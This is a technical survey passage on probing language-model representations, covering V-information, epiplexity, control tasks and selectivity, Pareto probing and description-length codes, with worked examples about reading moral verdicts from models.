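Zhang and colleagues used these measures to test datasets for shortcuts. In a collection of tweets labeled for hate speech and offensive language, the full text contained 0.649 bits that the small language model DistilGPT2 could use. A set of offensive words alone contained 0.563 bits, or 87% as much. They also examined preference datasets, which record people's choices between pairs of responses and which developers use to train chat models. The difference in length between the two responses often helped predict the choice. A reader could therefore predict such choices fairly well from length alone, and the usable information it extracted would be weak evidence of what people value.

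### Single examples

An average over a dataset can hide the cases that matter most. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a pointwise version for a single input x with label y:

PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the best predictor in V without the input, and g′ is the best with it. Averaging PVI over the data distribution gives the V-information. For balanced verdicts, g assigns 50% to each, so its loss is 1 bit. If g′ takes a story as input and assigns the panel's verdict a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.15 bits and the story's PVI is 0.85. If g′ assigns the panel's verdict only 5%, its loss is 4.32 bits and the PVI is −3.32. The average can't be negative, but the PVI of a single example can be, because the input may lower the probability that the predictor assigns to the recorded label.

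Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. "Cynthia chewed", labeled ungrammatical in the dataset, scored −3.51, and "It is a golden hair", labeled grammatical, scored −3.25. The researchers concluded that some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabeled. Scores from different models correlated above 0.80 on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on the grammar data.

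For moral judgements, a strongly negative score would identify stories worth re-examining. The researcher could not tell from the score alone whether the panel had made a mistake, held an unusual view, or judged a story that depended on a consideration the reader could not detect. The score also depends on the rest of the dataset. The same remark can be easy to classify among restaurant reviews and harder among film reviews, even for the same family of predictors.

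### Readers with little data

V-information assumes that the reader finds the best predictor in V, however many labeled examples that takes. A linear reader may therefore extract the same number of usable bits from two representations even though one requires far more labels than the other. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, object to this assumption and limit the reader's data instead of its class of predictors.

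Their reader is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior distribution over the parameters θ of its predictors and updates it on a dataset d_N of N examples. Averaging the predictors' outputs by their updated probabilities gives the agent's belief p_θ. For a representation R and a label T, the Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R→T|d_N) = H_θ(T|d_N) − H_θ(T|R,d_N)

Each term is the average of −log₂ p_θ over the true distribution of cases, where p_θ represents the agent's beliefs.

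This quantity can be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell describe an agent that expects two variables to match more often than chance, although they are independent. With two equally likely classes and no data, the agent gives the class that matches the side information a probability of 2/3. Its average loss is 1 bit without the side information and (0.585 + 1.585)/2 = 1.085 bits with it, so the quantity is −0.085 bits. More data would correct the agent's false belief that the variables are related.

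In their setup, a representation provides 0 bits before the agent has seen any data. As the amount of data N grows, and under technical conditions, the value approaches the mutual information if the agent's prior allows for the true distribution. Otherwise it approaches the V-information for the family of predictors that the prior allows. In their experiments on parts of speech and grammatical relations, high-dimensional representations such as BERT's hurt when data was very scarce, because the probe overfitted and did worse than one that ignored the text. With plentiful English data, ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, provided the most information. A ranking of representations by usable information may therefore depend on the number of labels. Description length probing measures the same kind of effort with a single total.

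### Limits on running time

Another way to restrict the reader is to limit how long it can compute. Pseudorandom generators are a good test of such a limit, because their output is simple to an unlimited reader and looks like noise to a fast one. A generator G turns a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. It is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time test D, even with some extra advice for each seed length, can tell its output from truly random bits:

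|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| ≤ ε(k)

Here s is a random seed, u is a random string of n bits, and ε(k) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in k. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Its output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, since the seed determines the whole output. A reader who can't search through the 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds will find the million bits almost entirely unpredictable.

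Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define two quantities that fit this reader. Their starting point is a T-time probabilistic model, a program that can do two things within T(n) steps: compute the probability of any given string of n bits, and draw a sample from the same distribution. Let 𝒫_T be the set of such programs and |P| the length of program P in bits. For a random string X, the best model is

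P* = argmin {|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]}, over all P in 𝒫_T

with ties going to the shortest program. The first term is the cost of writing down the model, and the second is the average cost of encoding the data with it. Finzi and colleagues then split the total:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, the structure that a reader with this time limit finds worth describing. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable. A string of n truly random bits has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A string that simply alternates 0 and 1 has little of either.

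For a pseudorandom generator and polynomial-time models, they prove that

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c and S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k)

where U_k is a uniformly random seed and c is a constant. The proof turns any model that predicts the output well into a test that breaks the generator. Consider the strings that a fast model encodes with a saving of at least t bits, meaning that it gives each a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities sum to one, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2^−t. Checking whether a string belongs to this group is a fast test, so for the generator's output the probability can be at most 2^−t + ε(k). Adding these limits for t = 1 to n gives an average saving of at most 1 + nε(k) bits. The time-bounded entropy is therefore almost n. A model that assigns equal probabilities costs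 only n + c bits in total, which leaves almost no room for epiplexity.

So computation can make data harder to predict as well as easier. A short, fast program turned k unpredictable bits into nearly n unpredictable bits. Knowing the program doesn't help, because a model of the output has to assign probabilities to strings without access to the seed.

Finzi and colleagues also criticize V-information for limiting only the time it takes to run a predictor and not the time it takes to find one. In the RSA example, suppose that all the messages use the same key and that V contains every polynomial-time predictor. One of these predictors has the private key written into it and decrypts everything quickly. The infimum includes this predictor, so the encrypted messages count as fully usable even though nobody could find that predictor. Under the definitions of Finzi and colleagues, a model must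 either use running time to find the key or store the key, which makes the model longer. Storing it adds only a few thousand bits, though, and on a large enough archive the key would shorten the encoding of the data by more than that. Their practical estimates are stricter and count the computation needed to train a neural network on the data.

### Why epiplexity does not measure decoding cost

Epiplexity measures how much structure a limited learner can acquire from data, not how much work it takes to read a particular piece of knowledge out of a trained model. Finzi and colleagues state that it also does not account for whether the structure is relevant to a given task. A large corpus about chess and a large corpus about family quarrels could have the same epiplexity, although only the second would help much with moral verdicts.

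The researchers trained language models to predict the result of running simple grid programs, called cellular automata, for 48 steps. The models quickly learned the regular patterns of rule 15, which yielded little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. Under rule 54, whose patterns are complex but partly predictable, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high. Among natural datasets, web text had more epiplexity than chess games or images, and more than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. Text's higher epiplexity may help explain why pretraining on it transfers so widely, but it doesn't show how easily anyone could extract information from the resulting model.

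Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) prove in *Compositional Objectives* that two representations can have identical scores on a mathematical stand-in for epiplexity even when a linear classifier can read the labels perfectly from one and only at chance level from the other. The proof covers only the stand-in, which researchers use because epiplexity itself takes a lot of compute to calculate.

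Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version that comes closer to the problem of value extraction. In this version, the program has access to a fixed string, which could be a trained model, and the goal is to find the shortest combined description of the program and the data. They mention this use but do not pursue it.

### Does the choice of V decide the answer?

The obvious objection to V-information is that the researcher chooses V. The choice can affect more than the size of the result. In the doctor example, let one model's representation consist of the two bits a and b, and let another's be a single bit that matches the correct label 90% of the time. These are the usable bits in each:

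| Reader | Two bits a and b | One bit, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0 | 0.53 |
| MLP | 1 | 0.53 |

The logistic reader extracts more information from the second model, and the MLP reader extracts more from the first. A claim that one model represents the doctor's conduct better than the other is therefore incomplete without a specified reader.

Xu and colleagues reply that V-information is explicit about its assumptions "as a feature instead of a bug". Mutual information also involves a choice of V, the set of all functions, which makes all representations that preserve the input equally informative. Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about the form in which a model encodes a property. They recommend choosing it for "theory-external reasons" and decline to name a correct family. In value extraction, there is often such a reason. If a developer plans to use a linear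 probe as a reward, the relevant measure is the number of bits a linear probe can use, and additional information that only an MLP could extract doesn't help.

This reply works if the researcher fixes V before seeing the results. Someone who tries ten families and reports the most flattering one has stated an assumption but has not tested it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) addresses a similar problem with baselines, where each choice changes the quantity under study. It specifies several comparisons in advance and enriches the baseline step by step while keeping the target fixed. Researchers could do the same with V by reporting results for a series of nested families, from linear probes to large MLPs. In the doctor example, usable information would then jump from 0 bits to 1, which is more informative about how the model encodes the label than either number alone.

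A harder problem is that a small family of predictors may already contain the answer. Suppose that, for the catalogue that gives every story a serial number, V contains only constant predictions and one other predictor, which looks up each number and returns the panel's verdict. This V is tiny and satisfies optional ignorance, yet the serial numbers carry a full bit of V-information about the verdicts. The predictor already stores the verdicts, just as the labels on Aaronson's waterfall already contained the chess moves. A milder version occurs in practice when researchers estimate V-information by fine-tuning BERT. The reader starts with everything BERT learned in pretraining, which affects the result when data is limited. A linear probe starts without that knowledge, but it can have tens of thousands of weights to fit to human labels, and V-information does not account for what the probe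 learns from them.

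## Control tasks and the trade-off between probe accuracy and complexity

Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorize the labels in its training data. The researcher keeps the same representations and kind of probe but replaces the real labels with random ones, giving each word the same label every time it appears. No model can have learned these labels in pretraining, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing them.

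### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang build the control task for part-of-speech tagging in four steps:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. For each word, draw one of the 45 parts of speech at random, with common ones more likely. "Dog" might draw "past-tense verb".
3. Give every occurrence of the word that label, in the training and the test sentences, whatever the context.
4. Train a probe on the representations to predict the random labels, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

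Because the control task draws its labels in proportion to their real frequencies, guessing the most common label is about equally accurate in both tasks. Knowing grammar doesn't help with the control task, because words like "dog" and "cat" have unrelated labels. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and recall its label. It can do this only for words it saw in training, which limits its accuracy. If 95% of the words in the test sentences also occur in training, and guessing gets 10% of the others right, no probe can be expected to score above 95.5%.

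Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for a second task, in which the probe finds the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", for example, "dog" depends on "barked". The possible answers are positions in the sentence, so longer sentences have more of them. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last.

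### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo. For the dependency task, the simplest probe was bilinear, which scores a pair of words by combining their vectors through a single matrix. With default settings, they obtained these results, in percent:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
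| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe at tagging parts of speech, but 21.6 points more accurate at predicting random labels. The MLP's high tagging accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The linear probe also memorized a lot, since it recalled the random label for 71% of words. On the dependency task, the one-hidden-layer MLP learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the real grammar.

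Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The table shows the linear probe's results on parts of speech. The first row is a baseline with an untrained network on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors:

| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

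Probes on layer 2 were less accurate than probes on layer 1 and hardly more accurate than probes on the untrained network. But they were also worse at memorizing random labels, which suggests that word identity is less accessible in layer 2. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, so it may explain the higher accuracy on layer 1. Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative to the view that layer 1 represents grammar better, but their data do not show which explanation is correct. A later analysis using conditional V-information supported part of their explanation, since accounting for the word layer halved the gap between the two layers.

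### Which limits make a probe selective

Hewitt and Liang then tried to make their probes more selective without losing accuracy. For parts of speech, the most effective method was to shrink the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. The MLP's accuracy on the real task fell by only 0.1 points, to 97.2%, while its accuracy on the control task fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Limiting the linear probe's matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0. Most of a standard probe's capacity is therefore unnecessary for this task.

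Two other methods increased selectivity in some settings. Training on fewer sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective, because general rules take fewer examples to learn than a separate label for each word. But it greatly reduced accuracy on dependencies. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, raised the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer dependency MLP from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

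Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, was the most popular way to limit probe complexity at the time. It didn't make the part-of-speech MLPs more selective. At a dropout rate of 0.4, selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 for the one-hidden-layer MLP and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the two-layer MLP. Dropout did help the simplest probes, raising the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early had little effect on the part-of-speech probes, though it helped the dependency MLPs.

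Dropout's failure is less surprising given that dropout is meant to help a network do well on new data. In a control task, memorizing labels helps with that too, because the label memorized for "dog" is still correct when the word appears in a new sentence.

Linear and bilinear probes remained the most selective after this tuning, but the most accurate tuned dependency probe was an MLP, with 92.8% accuracy compared with 91.0% for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about sentence structure is not available to a bilinear probe, and that an MLP is sometimes the right choice.

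### What control accuracy measures

Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. Accuracy on the control task does not depend only on the probe, which makes this interpretation less safe.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared three readers of GPT-2, an early language model. Two were a linear probe and an MLP. The third was a learned prefix, a series of artificial tokens placed before the text and trained to make GPT-2 itself output the label while its own parameters stay fixed. The researchers ran each reader on the pretrained model and on a copy with random parameters, and got these accuracies, in percent:

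| Reader | Pretrained, real | Pretrained, control | Random, real | Random, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Resetting the model lowered control accuracy by 24 points for the MLP and 67 points for the prefix, so the control task does not measure only the reader's capacity to memorize. Pretraining had made words easier to identify, which helps with any task that depends on word identity, including an arbitrary one.

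The two ways of checking a reader also led to opposite conclusions about the prefix. On the pretrained model, it had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.80, which made it the worst reader by Hewitt and Liang's measure. But it was the best by the random-model test, because it learned almost nothing from the random model and barely outperformed always guessing the most common label. Li and colleagues trust the random-model test. However, the prefix works through the model's own layers, so random layers may have prevented it from learning anything, including things it could have learned from the labels with the pretrained model.

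This result counts against using control accuracy as a measure of the probe alone. It doesn't undermine Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers, which relied on some representations making memorization easier than others. Hewitt and Liang compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on both skill and materials.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, analyze selectivity in bits. Pimentel and colleagues had called the distinction between the information in the representation and the probe's own fit a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz defend the distinction because the two are separate terms in the formula for the log loss. They also argue that control tasks are nearly equivalent to control functions, which randomize the representation instead of the labels.

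Let T be the real label, C the control label, R the representation, and K_T and K_C the probe's average extra loss on each task from not knowing the true probabilities. The selectivity in bits is the control loss minus the real loss:

H_q(C|R) − H_q(T|R) = [H(C) − H(T)] + I(T;R) − I(C;R) + K_C − K_T

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the representation, so I(C;R) = 0. The term in brackets doesn't depend on the probe. This leaves the mutual information I(T;R) with an error of K_C − K_T. Control functions have an error of the same form.

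Hewitt and Liang's control labels do not satisfy this assumption. Each word keeps its random label, so a representation that identifies the word also determines the label, and I(C;R) = H(C). The right-hand side then reduces to K_C − H_q(T|R), which is the probe's difficulty in memorizing the random labels minus its loss on the real task. A probe without limits has no difficulty in memorizing, so its selectivity is −H(T|R), which is never above zero, and only a limited probe can have high selectivity.

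The experiments give the equivalence little support either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 settings and ranked them by both criteria. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They consider this strong agreement because measuring the same criterion in accuracy and in log loss gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But with correlations this low, a probe's rank on one criterion predicts very little about its rank on the other.

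### The dispute over simple probes

Control tasks became part of a wider disagreement about whether probes should be simple. Pimentel and colleagues want the most accurate probe available, because a simple one may miss information that the representation contains. They also object to control tasks because maximizing selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing. Memory is part of knowing a language, since people have to learn each word individually.

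They also find the control task too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it has the same label everywhere. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table that returns each word's training label, or the most common label if the word is new.

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same errors. Hewitt and Liang's MLP often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name instead of a singular one, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP had combined separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name into a distinction that ELMo itself did not make. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP was more accurate overall, so choosing the linear probe would lead to more errors.

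The main argument for simple probes is that they test whether information is easy to extract. Alain and Bengio, who popularized linear probes, argued that the purpose of a deep classifier is to produce a final representation that a linear classifier can easily use. On this view, a probe that needs many layers has done part of the model's work. Saphra and Lopez objected that most networks are not trained to make information linearly separable, so we have little reason to expect that they will.

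The choice between a simple and a complex probe may matter less for ranking models than for judging a single one. Belinkov cites several studies in which simple and complex probes ranked representations the same way, but notes that ranking by selectivity can reverse the order, as it did for ELMo's layers.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different quantities. The most accurate probe gives the best estimate of mutual information, while a simple probe estimates how much information a limited reader can use. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that simple probes may reveal whether information has a structure that later users can exploit. Pimentel and Cotterell's data-limited agent is another way to define ease of extraction, based on the complexity of the task rather than the size of the probe. Someone who wants to extract values from a model needs to know how easy the extraction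 is, and therefore needs a way to measure a probe's complexity.

### Pareto probing

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argue in *Pareto Probing* (2020) that researchers should report a probe's accuracy and complexity together, because either measure can be gamed on its own. Maximizing accuracy alone favors ever more powerful probes, and in the limit their results describe the text rather than the representation, as the input-preservation argument implies.

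Anyone who minimizes probe complexity alone will prefer a one-hot encoding, which gives each word its own position in a long vector, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The encoding contains no knowledge of grammar, but a linear probe can use it as a lookup table, with one column of weights for each word. Such a table does well on simple tasks. In English, for example, giving each word its most common label from the training data yields 86% accuracy on a coarser set of parts of speech.

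"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" compares probes using Pareto optimality, a concept from economics. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes shows the Pareto frontier, the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. The Pareto hypervolume is the area under this frontier up to a fixed maximum complexity. The paper recommends showing the whole curve as well, because two frontiers can cross.

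They measure complexity in two ways. Parametric measures use the probe's weights. For a linear probe softmax(Wh), one is the rank of W, which is the number of its nonzero singular values. Another is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of those values. The rank sets a hard limit on what the probe can compute, whereas the nuclear norm enters the training objective as a penalty:

total log loss + λ‖W‖*

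Raising λ makes the probe simpler and usually less accurate. These measures can only compare probes of the same type.

Non-parametric measures of complexity work for any probe because they test how well the probe memorizes. In the label-shuffled version, the researchers shuffle the labels across occurrences of words in the training set and record the probe's accuracy on the same set. In the fully shuffled version, they also shuffle the words, so that the probe can't use the structure of real sentences to memorize the labels. Both versions differ from Hewitt and Liang's control task, where every occurrence of a word has the same random label and the researcher measures accuracy on new sentences.

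"Pareto Probing" tested five languages, training 100 linear probes and 50 networks with up to five hidden layers for each combination of language, representation and task. Simple probes did about as well as complex ones on parts of speech. When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors made up the entire frontier in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, so BERT was not the best choice at any level of complexity in those languages. The comparison may favor the one-hot encoding because its word vectors were trained along with the probe, so some of the memorizing could have happened outside the matrix W.

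The authors concluded that the task was too easy, and switched to dependency parsing, where the probe must recover the structure of the whole sentence. These are the hypervolumes under the label-shuffled measure, where higher is better:

| Language | Parts of speech, BERT | Parts of speech, fastText | Parsing, BERT | Parsing, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
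| English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

On part-of-speech tagging, BERT's advantage over fastText was small or negative in every language. On parsing, the advantage was clear in Basque, English and Finnish and smaller in Turkish. The exception was Marathi, which had only about 3,000 words of training data. Using a harder task didn't remove the problem with simplicity, because one-hot vectors still gave the best results for the very simplest parsing probes when complexity was measured by the nuclear norm.

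Moral questions that can be answered with a list of words may hide what a model has learned. Stories in which the same act is wrong in one context and acceptable in another would be a better test for value extraction.

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) measures a probe's complexity as the number of bits needed to transmit its parameters, which makes it possible to compare probes of different types. Its method searches for a subset of the model's own weights that performs the task when the rest are switched off, rather than adding a network on top of the model. According to Belinkov, this subnetwork probe achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity than an MLP.

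### Control labels in current research

Researchers still use control tasks for properties of individual words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used selectivity to track when two Pythia language models acquired twelve linguistic properties during pretraining. For statistics about pairs or triples of words, they assigned a random label to each pair or triple. Selectivity stayed negative throughout pretraining for two properties, the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and a word's depth in the sentence's structure. A word's values for these properties vary from sentence to sentence, while its control label stays the same, so memorizing the control labels was probably easier than predicting the properties. Negative selectivity does not mean that the model lacks the information.

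Control tasks are harder to extend to whole sentences or stories, as Belinkov points out. Memorizing random labels helps a probe only if the same items appear again in the test set. If each story appears once, nothing in the training data reveals the random label of a new story, so every probe scores at chance on the control task. Selectivity is then accuracy minus a constant and contains no information about the probe's capacity.

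Several 2026 studies use controls of this kind. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned each question in a visual test a random answer from A to D. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another, and its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task where guessing scores 50%. Such a check can expose mistakes, such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it cannot show that a probe found the real answers in the model instead of learning the task from its labels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used no control task because its training and test words did not overlap, which rules out memorizing individual words but not learning a general rule.

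Controls can also show that a score is easier to reach than it seems. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted a probe as correct if the right answer was among its top ten guesses. On a task about the colours of objects, MLP probes scored at least 82% on all six models tested, but control probes did as well or better. The task had only about eight possible colours, so a probe could succeed by listing them all.

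For moral and social judgements, the most relevant shortcut is often the wording of the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore used three controls. The first shuffled the training labels to check that the probe's success depended on pairing each representation with its correct label. The second replaced each representation with a random projection onto 64 dimensions to test how well a probe could do with only a crude summary. The third trained a classifier on short strings of letters from the text, without using the model's representations. If this classifier predicts the labels as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond the wording.

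In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) show how to design controls around a specific shortcut. They studied chains of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer, in two chat models on 25 reasoning tasks. They copied the representation at one position in a chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labeled the representation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. For each task, they trained a linear probe to predict this label and tested it on questions not used in training.

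They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen recovering state a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes averaged 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B. But early positions in a chain recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could beat guessing just by working out how far along the chain it was. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed two controls for this:

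- The origin control gives all states at the same position one random label. A probe can predict it only by identifying the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Every position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer depend on anything else about the state.

The average AUROC across tasks was:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
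|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position was therefore readable, but predictions based only on each position's success rate scored just 0.03 to 0.05 or so above guessing. All 50 probes beat their within-position controls. On Llama, the probe for multistep arithmetic had a higher AUROC than the one for understanding dates (0.879 against 0.852), but it beat its within-position control by only 0.180, compared with 0.320 for dates. Position could therefore explain much more of the arithmetic probe's success.

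When the researchers tested each probe on the other tasks, they used only the within-position control. The origin control would have been uninformative because a random label for the tenth position in one task is unrelated to the label for the tenth position in another. Llama's probes averaged 0.663 on the other tasks, and the control probes averaged 0.518.

These controls leave at least one other shortcut open. Shuffling labels within a position mixes states from different questions, so a probe that detected easy questions would also beat the control. Shuffling labels among the states of each question would test for this.

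The same design could work for moral verdicts. Suppose a researcher worries that a probe relies only on the word "stole". An origin control would give all the stories containing "stole" the same random verdict, to measure how easily the probe can detect the word. A within-word control would shuffle the panel's real verdicts among those stories. This would preserve how often the panel condemns stealing, but remove the difference between someone who stole a wallet and someone who stole back their own bicycle. A probe that did better on the real verdicts than on the shuffled ones would have to be using more than the word, although it might still have learned the difference from the panel's verdicts and not from the model.

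## Description length: counting the effort a probe needs

Control tasks give only an indirect sign of how much a probe learns from its training labels. Description length combines this learning with the probe's remaining errors by counting the bits needed to send a set of labels to someone who already has the representations, including any bits needed to convey the probe. If the representations make a property easy to read, a simple probe or a few labels will reveal the pattern, and the other labels will take few bits to send.

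### Sending labels to someone who has the representations

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, describe the problem as a message between two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the representations x₁, …, xₙ of n inputs, such as short stories. Only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

If there are K possible labels and Alice ignores the stories, each label takes log₂ K bits. This is the uniform code, and its total length is n log₂ K, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts. Alice can do better if she and Bob share a probe p that predicts the labels. By a standard result in information theory, she can then send them in

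L_p = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

bits, plus at most one more for the whole sequence. This is the probe's total log loss. A probe that gave the correct verdict a probability of 90% every time would cut the 1,000 bits to 152.

But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, because Alice trained it on labels he hasn't seen. V-information assumes that the reader already has the best predictor in V, so a table of verdicts inside V could make the catalogue's serial numbers look informative. But in this setup, Alice would first have to send Bob the table, which holds one verdict per story, so she would save nothing.

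A code that uses the representation can be shorter than one based only on how common each label is, but the average saving per label cannot exceed the mutual information between representation and label. A short code therefore requires mutual information, but the catalogue shows that mutual information is not enough.

### Two-part and variational codes

The most direct solution is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the probe's parameters θ and then the labels:

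L_two-part = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α(θ) over the probe's m parameters and on a precision δ to which Alice rounds each one. The rounded parameters have probability of about α(θ)δᵐ under the prior, so sending them takes L(θ) = −log₂(α(θ)δᵐ) bits.

This is very wasteful for neural probes. With representations of 1,000 numbers, a linear probe for a yes-or-no label has about 1,000 weights. At 16 bits each, they take 16,000 bits, while the uniform code sends 1,000 labels in 1,000 bits. Most of that precision is unnecessary, because small changes to many of the weights would hardly affect the predictions.

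The variational code removes the waste. Alice trains a distribution β(θ) over the weights instead of a single set of them, draws θ from β at random, and sends it in −log₂(α(θ)δᵐ) bits. Her draw used up about −log₂(β(θ)δᵐ) random bits. Once Bob has the labels, he can work out β himself and recover those random bits, so Alice can make them carry part of some other message. Subtracting them leaves a net cost of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), in which the precision δ has cancelled out. The average over β gives the full code:

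L_var = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)], with θ drawn from β

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. Training minimizes their sum. If the labels carry no information about a weight, that weight keeps its prior distribution and adds no bits. If the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training on the labels changes it to one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight adds 3.3 bits.

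### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the probe at all. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, the initial weights and a training procedure, so that both will get the same probe if they train on the same labels. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code. Both of them train a probe on these labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They then train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the total is

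L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations), summed over i = 1 to S−1

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. The probe always predicts labels it has not trained on, so memorizing old ones doesn't shorten the code unless it helps with new ones.

Suppose Alice has 1,024 stories and wants to send two properties of each: whether someone comes to harm, and whether the harm was justified. Half of the labels for each property are "yes". A probe learns the first property from a handful of examples and the second much more slowly, but reaches 90% accuracy on both. If its confidence always matches its accuracy, a label costs 1 bit at 50% accuracy, 0.72 bits at 80% and 0.47 bits at 90%:

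| Labels sent | Labels in training | Accuracy, harm | Bits, harm | Accuracy, justified | Bits, justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0 | – | 16 | – | 16 |
| 17–32 | 16 | 80% | 12 | 50% | 16 |
| 33–64 | 32 | 90% | 15 | 50% | 32 |
| 65–128 | 64 | 90% | 30 | 60% | 62 |
| 129–256 | 128 | 90% | 60 | 70% | 113 |
| 257–512 | 256 | 90% | 120 | 80% | 185 |
| 513–1,024 | 512 | 90% | 240 | 90% | 240 |
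| Total | | | 493 | | 664 |

A test of the final probes would find no difference between the two properties, but the second takes 171 more bits to send.

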